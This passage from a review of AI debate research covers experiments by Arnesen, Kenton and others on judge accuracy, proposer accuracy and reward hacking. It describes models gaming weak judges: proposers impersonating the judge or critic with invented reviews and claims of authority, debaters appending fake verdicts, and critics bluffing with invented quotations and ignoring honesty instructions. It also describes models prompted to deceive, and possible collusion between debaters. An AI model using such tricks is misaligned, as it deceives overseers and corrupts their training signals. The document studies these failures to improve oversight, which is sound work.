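The one-turn debates also help explain the two-point gap. With only one turn, debate and double consultancy both produce two speeches written independently, and the models differ only in how they were trained. Before self-play, the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and these differences were statistically significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore seems to make speeches more useful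 to the judge even when the speakers can't respond to each other, and this could account for all of debate's lead over double consultancy. However, the final checkpoint is the most fully trained consultant, so if its better result was not luck, the consultants may have been catching up.

An earlier experiment found no such advantage. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), a progress report that Arnesen posted before the paper, compared 16 debaters in one-turn debates, using four fine-tuned models with four best-of-N settings each. The judge was significantly more accurate with debate than with ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01), but debate and double consultancy were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.38). Accuracy also rose with the models' skill in almost the same way in both. Only one of the four models had gone through direct preference optimisation, so the two kinds of training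 had less opportunity to produce different speeches. The post predicted that the value of debate training would appear in longer debates or with more capable models. The later experiment did find an advantage, but it was already present in one-turn debates, and a second turn did not increase the judge's accuracy.

The one-turn result does not rule out a small benefit from rebuttal. A single checkpoint's accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so a benefit of one or two points would be hard to detect. One-turn debaters can also still criticise the other side, because each knows from the start which answer its opponent will defend and is prompted to attack it. A debater can reply in advance to arguments it anticipates, but it cannot respond to a particular quotation or claim that the opponent has just made.

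Even the two-turn format allows little rebuttal. Both sides write their second speeches at the same time, and then the debate ends, so no one can defend an argument against a rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues did not test the longer exchanges that Irving and colleagues had in mind.

### What the models learned to write

If training improved the speeches without improving rebuttal, the improvement may have come from the evidence. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the model before self-play. The consultants used 70% fewer quotes by the end of training, although this trend was barely significant because the amount varied so much. They also became repetitive. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

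The consultants won more often while quoting less, which is odd given the prompts. They were told to present new material in each speech, and the judge in consultancy was told to trust only verified quotations and ignore everything else the consultant claimed. So the judge was probably responding to something it had been instructed to disregard.

Quoting more of the story should help a judge that can't see it. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only its own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Any prose of the debaters' own helped the side with the wrong answer, because debaters can invent claims about the story but not verified quotations.

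This makes it plausible that the trained debaters helped the judge by quoting more, but Arnesen and colleagues did not test it directly, such as by removing the extra quotations and running the judge again. The number of quoted words is also weak evidence of their quality. In the earlier experiment, samarnesen gave GPT-4-Turbo only the quotations from a speech and asked which answer they supported. It picked the speaker's side 59% to 72% of the time, depending on which model wrote the speech. The model trained with direct preference optimisation scored best, but the difference was too small to conclude much from.

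The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation either. A two-turn debate gives each side twice as many speeches in which to quote the story, but the judge was no more accurate than with one turn. Perhaps the best quotations usually appear in the opening speech, and later ones add little. This would fit Khan and colleagues' observation that debaters arguing for the correct answer often repeated quotations from earlier rounds when they needed new ones.

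### Testing the speeches on a second judge

To check for judge hacking, Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o evaluate the same models. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants.

The test assumes that a good argument should persuade most competent judges, whereas a trick may work on only one. samarnesen describes two such tricks from the earlier stage of the project. In one, the debater with the wrong answer began and ended its speech by restating the question and asserting that its answer was correct. In the other, it ended its speech with a line that imitated the judge's verdict and named itself the winner. Both raised the error rate of an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge by ten percentage points, but neither had any effect after the researchers fine-tuned the judge. A debater that relied on these tricks would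 have won much more often with the ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge than with the fine-tuned one.

By this test, the debaters' improvement looks mostly genuine, while some of the consultants' looks specific to the judge they trained with. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that tricks work less well when the debater has an opponent. A judge may accept an unsupported claim when reading it alone but find it weak next to one backed by a quotation. An opponent helps only if the judge notices the difference. If a trick still works when the judge can see the opposing speech, debate training rewards it just as consultancy training does.

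The two correlations are not entirely comparable. A consultant can win more often because the judge is trusting, but in a debate even a trusting judge has to choose one side. The consultants' win rates also covered a narrower range than the debaters', so random variation made up more of the differences between them, which lowers the correlation.

A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't rule out that the debaters exploited errors common to both judges. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer and probably share some biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge from another company, or a person, would be a stronger test. Agreement between judges about who argues better also doesn't show that either judge is finding the truth more often.

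### Poor rebuttals or an unresponsive judge?

Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations for why rebuttal didn't help. The debaters may have been bad at it, or the judge may have failed to benefit from reading it. More capable models might fix the first problem without any change to the method, but if the problem is the judge, better rebuttals wouldn't help.

Some evidence suggests that the debaters were at fault. In the published debate about the travelling family, each debater begins its second speech by claiming that the other's argument "is based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. This doesn't help the judge decide which side is right, because either side can make the claim equally easily. A useful rebuttal would be one that only the side with the true answer could make, such as quoting a line from the story that contradicts the opponent's reading.

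Larger models also had trouble with rebuttal. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had failed to respond adequately to its opponent. Poor use of evidence was much more common, and some debates had both problems. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant change in judge accuracy when they cut debates from three turns to one, but suggested that training might teach models to use later turns to attack earlier claims. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters had such training, but only with a small model and one chance to reply.

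Other evidence points to limits in the judge. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. But when selecting arguments for the debaters, GPT-4-Turbo rated those for the wrong answer as less convincing in later rounds and those for the correct answer as more convincing. The later rounds may therefore have contained useful information that made GPT-4-Turbo more confident in verdicts it already had right, without changing many wrong ones.

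The self-play judge also had to reply with only a name and a confidence level, so it could not work through in writing whether a rebuttal succeeded. But this may not have mattered much, since samarnesen saw no benefit in the earlier experiment from letting judges reason before their verdicts.

Both explanations may be partly right. Julian Michael argues in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that models are still weak at debating and judging, which fits either explanation. Later results on other tasks are also mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that a rebuttal turn helped a deliberately weakened judge but not their standard one.

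To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give the same judge rebuttals written by skilled human debaters. If its accuracy rose, the models' rebuttals were the problem. Researchers could also show the judge each two-turn debate with and without the second speeches, to see how often a rebuttal changes the verdict and in which direction. They can't learn this by comparing the one-turn and two-turn debates, because different models wrote the speeches.

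## Should success be measured by the judge's verdicts or by the model's answers?

The reading experiments tested whether debate made the judge more accurate. In 2026, several groups let a proposer choose its own answers and tested whether those answers became more accurate. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. An experiment with assigned sides can't measure it, because the experimenter picks the answers. Proposer accuracy is the most important measure for users if the developer deploys the model without the debate, because they then receive only the answer.

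### Why the judge's raw accuracy misleads

In the QuALITY debates, the judge chose between one correct answer and one wrong one, so guessing always gave about 50% accuracy. When a proposer gives its own answer and the judge accepts or rejects it, an unskilled judge's accuracy depends on the proposer. A judge that accepts every answer is right as often as the proposer is. If training raises the proposer's accuracy from 70% to 90%, the judge's accuracy also rises from 70% to 90%, although the judge still can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

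A judge with some skill has the same problem in a milder form. As in the earlier formulas for consultancy, let a be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a share p of the proposer's answers are correct,

judge accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

A judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 is 81% accurate when p is 0.7 and 87% accurate when p is 0.9. Accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse at recognising both correct and incorrect answers. If a falls to 0.88 and b rises to 0.5 while p goes from 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy still increases from 81% to 84%.

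### The Matthews correlation coefficient

For this reason, Kenton and colleagues score the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth when each is coded as 0 or 1. A judge that is always right scores +1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0 on average. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC over accuracy because a high score requires good results on both the cases coded 1 and the cases coded 0.

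Suppose the proposer solves 70 of 100 problems and the judge again has a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. The verdicts then fall into four groups:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 63 true positives (TP) | 7 false negatives (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | 12 false positives (FP) | 18 true negatives (TN) |

The coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

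= (63 × 18 − 12 × 7) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25) ≈ 0.53

For a judge that accepts everything, the right-hand column contains only zeros and the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a tiny number and show that the MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks, so they assign this judge an MCC of 0. The judge gets that score whether the proposer is right 70% or 90% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. A fall in this coefficient can show that the judge has started accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones.

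However, MCC also depends on how often the proposer is right. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while a and b stay the same, MCC falls from 0.53 to 0.42. A measure without this problem is Youden's index, J = a − b, which is 0.5 in both cases. The two are related by

MCC = J × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

where q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A falling MCC may therefore partly reflect a better proposer. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Mind your prevalence!* (2024) gives an example where MCC is higher on one test set than on another even though the classifier recognises both classes less well.

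This effect is probably small in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where proposer accuracy rose from roughly 65% to 75%. Over that range, the example judge's MCC would fall only from 0.53 to 0.52. Reporting a and b separately would remove the ambiguity.

Proposer accuracy and MCC also depend on the answer key. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that imperfect reference labels distort MCC and other common measures. Automatic answer checkers make such errors. In one of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi (2026) review in *Checking the Checkers*, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 10% of correct answers to mathematics problems. At that error rate, the proposer in the example above would appear to be right 63% of the time instead of 70%, and a flawless judge would have an MCC of 0.85 instead of 1.

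### A cheap substitute for training

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N as a substitute for reinforcement learning, partly because training results depend on settings such as the learning rate. Khan and colleagues had used best-of-N to study judge accuracy, but this experiment measured proposer accuracy.

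For each problem, the proposer writes 50 solutions and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. In a longer version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, which produces a tree of 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 complete debates. The judge is asked whether the solution is correct, and the proposer's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

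Once the tree is complete, the researchers can calculate how players of different strengths would do without generating more text. A best-of-m critic draws m of the 50 critiques at random and uses the one that gives the proposer the lowest score. The value of a solution is its average score against that critic. A best-of-n proposer draws n solutions and submits the one with the highest value. The draws are with replacement, so if N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the probability of submitting number k is

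(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The probability that the proposer submits the solution ranked k is the probability that every draw ranks k or lower, minus the probability that every draw ranks below k. With 50 solutions, a proposer that draws once submits the top solution 2% of the time, and a best-of-20 proposer submits it 33% of the time. Proposer accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over the correct solutions.

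Because n and m are separate, the researchers can strengthen one player and leave the other unchanged. These invented scores show why a stronger critic might help:

| | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | After critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong solution | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Only the third critique exposes the error in the wrong solution. If the critic picks a critique at random, the wrong solution has the higher value, so a strong proposer submits it. The correct solution has the higher value when the critic always finds its best critique.

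The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both players and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, as the judge. The 28 problems came from three collections: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids). The researchers chose problems that Sonnet solved occasionally but no more than 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. For one problem, the debaters' roughly 52,500 responses cost around $500, and the judge cost another $3. At that price, all 28 would cost about $14,000.

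### What a critic and a rebuttal added

Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, the proposer's win rate rose but its accuracy fell. The judge gave its highest scores to incorrect programs that looked right, so stronger selection picked more of them.

Adding a critic countered this on the programming and Lean problems, where the proposer won less often but was right more often. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but on the Lean problems it lowered accuracy and the proposer won more often.

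Debate also gives the models more text in which to work on a problem, which could explain the gains. Arcadia Alignment tested this by removing the critic and giving the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean problems. On the programming problems, letting the judge reason in writing improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise made little difference.

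Optimising the critic with best-of-10 selection made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy, compared with a critic that simply followed its prompt. The same was true of rebuttals. The results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 problems chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time.

A follow-up comment on the post distinguishes averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques from picking the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on the programming problems with rebuttals. Even the unoptimised critic in the main experiment had the benefit of averaging, because each solution's value came from 50 critiques, whereas a solution without a critic received only one score. Some of the apparent benefit of an opponent may therefore come from having the judge assess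 each solution many times.

### Why the result for the critic is inconclusive

Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless, because the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. When the proposer draws few solutions, even a perfect critic can't help much. For example, if 30% of solutions are correct and the proposer draws two, at least one is correct only 51% of the time. A weak critic barely changes the solutions' ranking. A strong critic can change it more, but its results depend on a few critiques from the pool, so the estimates are noisier. On the programming problems with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

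The problems may also have been too easy. In two of the three collections, accuracy was already close to its ceiling when the proposer faced an ordinary critic and could reply. A stronger critic may help only once a proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one.

The average also hid differences between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding an input on which the program failed. One of these problems asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each, starting at the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula that fit the one example in the problem statement. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms with one point each, miscalculated the answer as 6, and found that the formula agreed. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of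 being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to 0.

The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point, one step to return, and an average of three more to reach the second. The formula was wrong, but the stronger critique also got the arithmetic wrong. The judge reached the right verdict after reading a faulty refutation, and might have been persuaded just as easily to reject a correct formula. On another programming problem, even the best critique did not include an input that broke the faulty program, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

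The researchers had also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often alleged several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. The researchers suspect that these false alarms made the judge distrust the valid criticism that followed.

### How best-of-N differs from training

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N shows which way training would push a model. Selection changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, and in some cases it was enough to produce judge hacking. Arcadia also cites Gao and others, who found that as win rate rises, accuracy follows a similar curve under best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning goes further along the curve, so best-of-20 may show only the beginning of it.

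Best-of-N also treats each problem separately and can only choose among things the model already writes. In training, a phrase that fools the judge on one problem becomes more likely on all the others, and it earns reward wherever it works. The judge in the main experiment also answered with a single word, while a judge in real training would probably reason first.

These differences may matter most for the critic. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. A proposer in training can learn over many steps what a fixed critic misses, whereas a best-of-20 proposer only chooses among 20 solutions. This could explain why an ordinary critic was enough in the best-of-20 experiment but not in theirs, although the models and tasks also differed.

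### The case for measuring the model's answers

The main argument for proposer accuracy is that it measures what users receive. A more accurate judge is of little use to them if the model they consult gives the same answers as before. Arcadia Alignment also points out that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, because the judge's rewards only have to be informative on average.

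Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make this precise for group relative policy optimisation. They consider a model that solves a given problem with probability p and a judge that makes random errors. In their simplified model of training,

rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its answers improve if J is above 0, drift if J is 0, and get worse if J is below 0. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

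Judge accuracy can give a very different impression of how useful the rewards are:

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | J | Accuracy when p = 0.7 | Accuracy when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 70% | 90% |
| Fairly reliable | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 81% | 87% |
| Very harsh | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 48% | 36% |

The very harsh judge is less accurate than a coin toss, but it accepts correct answers three times as often as wrong ones, so the proposer can still learn from it. The proposer can't learn anything from the judge that accepts everything, even when that judge is 90% accurate.

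Experiments with random errors mostly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards. But an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so a positive J does not guarantee success.

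### The case for measuring the judge's verdicts

Random errors are relatively harmless because the model can't learn to cause them. A language-model judge also makes errors that depend on what it reads, and the model can learn to exploit these. Suppose the fairly reliable judge always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, and that such answers make up 1% of the proposer's output when p is 0.7. J falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. But an answer with the phrase earns an average reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.9, so training makes the phrase more common and the judge accepts more and more wrong answers.

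Gupta and Joshi report a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems in which wrong answers earned the reward if they contained the word "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the rewards were correct. In another study in the survey, a model-based checker rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Researchers therefore need to test the judge on the proposer's current answers throughout training, because a good score at the start is weak evidence of accuracy later.

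The judge's verdicts may also get worse before the proposer's answers do. This matters because debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where developers can measure neither proposer accuracy nor MCC. Kenton and colleagues point out that on such tasks a developer can't save the model at its most accurate point and has to rely on training to remain stable. If two training methods reach the same peak accuracy on mathematics, the one that keeps the judge reliable is safer to use on tasks where developers can't measure accuracy.

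Judge accuracy matters directly when people use debates to check answers. A programmer might ask one model for a code change, ask another to criticise it, and have a third decide whether to accept it. Elasky and colleagues recommend this kind of procedure, without training, for tasks where a program can check the answers. It gave significantly better verdicts than consultancy in three of the five model pairings they tested. In the other two, debate did not help, and judges became much less likely to check the solution themselves once they had a critique to read.

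A good judge can also make a good proposer more useful. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, the fairly reliable judge accepts 85 of every 100 answers, and 81 of those are correct. Users who see only accepted answers therefore get a correct one about 95% of the time. Proposer accuracy alone doesn't show whether this filtering is possible.

The accuracy of the proposer's answers also doesn't show what the critic has learned. When both players share weights, a developer who deploys the proposer also deploys whatever the critic learned, including any habit of misleading the judge. In one training experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate raised proposer accuracy while the judge's MCC stayed stable. Carro and colleagues cite another, by Wells and others, in which the answers improved even as the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

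## Can debate training stop a model from exploiting a weak judge?

In the fullest test so far, debate training kept a model from exploiting its judge, but only when the researchers kept the critic's speeches short. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy rose and then fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and the model maintained its accuracy.

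### The same model, trained in different ways

The problems came from a private Google collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. A random half of the problems were used for training and the other half for testing. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained, which was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. This setup imitates a developer using an existing model to supervise the training of its successor.

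Kenton and colleagues compared three arrangements, in which the judge reads the proposer's solution alone, the solution and a critique, or the solution, a critique and the proposer's rebuttal. The judge votes eight times in each arrangement and gets nearly the same instructions. Even when there is no critic, the prompt names the critic as the winner if the proposer's answer is wrong.

A fourth run replaced the judge with the answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This run gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The other runs used the key only to measure results.

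### What the proposer learned without a critic

When the proposer had no opponent, its reward kept rising while the judge became steadily worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. The proposer's accuracy improved at first and then declined.

The model used crude methods to exploit the judge. It wrote comments in the voice of the judge or the absent critic, claimed authority, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. About 90% of its solutions included impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

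One late solution concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. If k of the first seven letters are left at lunch, there are k + 2 possibilities, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may be typed before, between or after the remaining letters. Adding these up over all choices of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, so it counted only the choices of remaining letters and got 2⁷ = 128. It followed this wrong answer with imaginary reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts). The judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted it.

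Although the judge's weights were fixed, its behaviour changed because it was reading different solutions. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A model that learns a trick of this kind on some problems can easily use it on others. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a model, it earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was far smaller when a judge gave the reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size made the model overfit badly with the answer key, but had less effect on how well it could persuade the judge on new problems. A model might therefore learn to use a trick everywhere after training on only a few problems where it works.

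In their blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that a proposer without a critic learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually find the judge's flaws unless something counteracts this. But how quickly this happens depends on the details. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) re-examines a well-known experiment in which training seemed to teach a model to mislead people about QuALITY stories. With a newer model and several bugs fixed, training appeared to make the answers much better.

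### What the critic changed

With a critic, the proposer's reward rose less, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Debate prevented a decline here but did not make the judge better over time, whereas Arnesen and colleagues saw judge accuracy rise slightly as their debaters trained.

The peaks on held-out problems were as follows:

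| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the proposer's answers |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.63% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between the solution-only peak and the ceiling, and debate closed this share of it:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

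The critic helped the model solve about two more problems in every hundred. The solution-only run had gained several points over the starting model, so most of the improvement in peak accuracy did not depend on debate. Kenton and colleagues consider the higher peak less important than the fact that it lasted, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The experiment used more training runs than the 2024 self-play result, which came from one final run. It included three solution-only runs with different random seeds and four debate runs, three with different word limits and one with a different prompt for the critic. The debate runs behaved similarly.

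The size of the difference in peaks is less certain. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, based on a lead of about three standard errors, each about 0.7 points. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. If the repeated attempts reduced the effective sample size to a quarter, the standard error would double and the probability would drop to about 93%. Even with the original standard error, raising debate's lead by one standard error changes the 45% to 60%, and lowering it by one changes the 45% to 30%. The ceiling also comes from a single run.

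Choosing the peak of each run may also make debate look slightly better than it is. Accuracy fluctuates from step to step, so a run that stays near its best for a long time has more chances to hit a high point by luck than one that soon declines. None of this affects the more important observation that only one of the two curves fell.

### How the critiques worked

Some critiques helped the judge catch a real error, as debate's supporters hope. In one problem, two sums add up to 8 and the task is to find the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer used a necessary condition to find a lower bound on one of the sums, assumed the sum could reach that bound, and got about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that no three positive numbers give that sum, because the equation they would have to satisfy has only one real root there. The judge checked this claim at length,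 agreed, and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to the proposer's answer that the error was easy to miss.

Other critiques were bluffs. When the proposer correctly solved a logarithm problem, the critic accused it of contradicting itself in a special case. The judge checked the algebra and accepted the solution.

By the end of training, the critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also objected to the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These objections occasionally won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

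The critic did this despite its instructions. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but conceding earned little reward, and by the end it rarely did. A second prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics trained with either prompt ended up behaving the same way.

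Kenton and colleagues do not see a dishonest critic as a problem in itself. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, though its job of attacking every solution is closer to a prosecutor's. Only the proposer's first answer matters at deployment, so a critic that lies is still useful if its attacks lead the proposer to give better answers. But the players share weights, so the deployed model may keep the critic's habits, and the experiment did not test for this.

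The proposer stopped impersonating the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which forms of exploitation debate prevents, or why the judge's performance holds up. They suspect that a reliable judge lets the model keep learning mathematics for longer before it turns to persuasion.

### Making the judge weaker

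A judge that can solve most problems may catch errors without help from either debater. To make the judge rely more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared all three arrangements.

When the proposer argued alone, it quickly exploited this judge. The judge's verdicts worsened more slowly with a critique, and more slowly still with a critique and a rebuttal. Proposer accuracy was also lowest when the proposer argued alone and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal, where it came close to the level reached under the standard judge with only a critique. The rebuttal therefore made up for much of the judge's weakness, although it had not helped with the standard judge in preliminary runs.

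Even with a rebuttal, the weakened judge got worse during training. Its correlation with the truth started lower than the standard judge's with a critique alone, and declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping the proposer accurate, though a poor judge also slows learning.

The arguments were less impressive than the curves. When the proposer could not reply, the critic relied on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it answered in the same style and added its own accusations, but the judge began to pay attention to mathematical details again.

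One published debate suggests how a simple rebuttal can help. The proposer had correctly solved xʸ = yˣ with y = ¾x. The critic named no error but urged the judge to examine how the proposer had differentiated a function. One version of the critic's prompt recommends this tactic when the critic can't find a mistake. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. A strong judge could have checked the derivative without help, which may be why the rebuttal helped only the weakened judge.

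### Telling the players to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate training could overcome instructions to deceive. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then write a visible solution with one subtle error that would lead to a wrong answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones.

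At first the proposer obeyed the misleading instructions, usually without much subtlety. It jumped to answers that its own calculations did not support and sometimes mentioned the instructions outright, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But its accuracy recovered during training, and in each arrangement it peaked at a level similar to that with ordinary prompts. By late training, its solutions looked just like those of a proposer that had never received the instructions.

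The proposer ignored the instruction even when it trained without a critic, probably because it is easier to win the judge's votes with correct answers than with convincing wrong ones. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer then began to exploit the judge, slightly later than usual because it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction. As before, debate led to a higher peak and made the judge harder to exploit.

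The misleading critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the weakened judge kept accepting them as real. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

In these runs, the reward had more influence than the prompt. Training overrode both the proposer's instruction to be wrong and the Honest Broker's instruction to be truthful. Prompting a model to be wrong is also a milder test than using a model whose earlier training has made it deceptive, a case Kenton and colleagues leave for later. With such a model, the proposer and critic might cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to start debate training while a model is still too well behaved to collude, and they regard debate as a less reliable check on models that are already misaligned.

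### Simpler remedies and a better-informed critic

Several simpler alternatives to a trained critic failed. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that the judge would recognize an incorrect solution more easily next to a correct one. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that read a single solution, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. This was a preliminary run without held-out problems, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

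Dividing the solution into short numbered steps did not help either. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the model had to put effort into the format instead of the mathematics. Neither letting the judge declare a draw nor using a frozen critic did better than having no critic.

The trained critic's reward levelled off early. To test whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. In one version, the critic had to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the true verdict, and it improved slowly.

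The model can therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but has trouble convincing the judge that they are wrong. The second version was harder than ordinary debate because the critic had to support correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may change its verdict too rarely, or that its verdicts may be too noisy to learn from.

One transcript from the experiment with misleading prompts shows how erratic the judge can be. The proposer had ruled out every case it considered but answered 1,024 anyway. The judge noticed the contradiction, but it miscalculated an eighth root and claimed to remember that 1,024 was the known answer. It corrected the root only after many more paragraphs, though its final verdict was right. A critic whose reward depends on such deliberations will often win or lose for reasons that have little to do with its critique.

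### Without word limits, the critic takes over

The stable results depended on limiting what the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, according to the blog post by Kenton and colleagues.

A dominant critic could ruin training in three ways. Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions to a problem, some of them correct, and the critic wins every vote against them. Each solution earns 0, the same as the average, so the model learns nothing about which ones were better. If a solution occasionally wins a vote, it may be because its wording withstood the critic's tricks, and training then reinforces that wording. The critic's updates also keep changing the weights it shares with the proposer. The published results don't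 show which of these effects caused the collapse.

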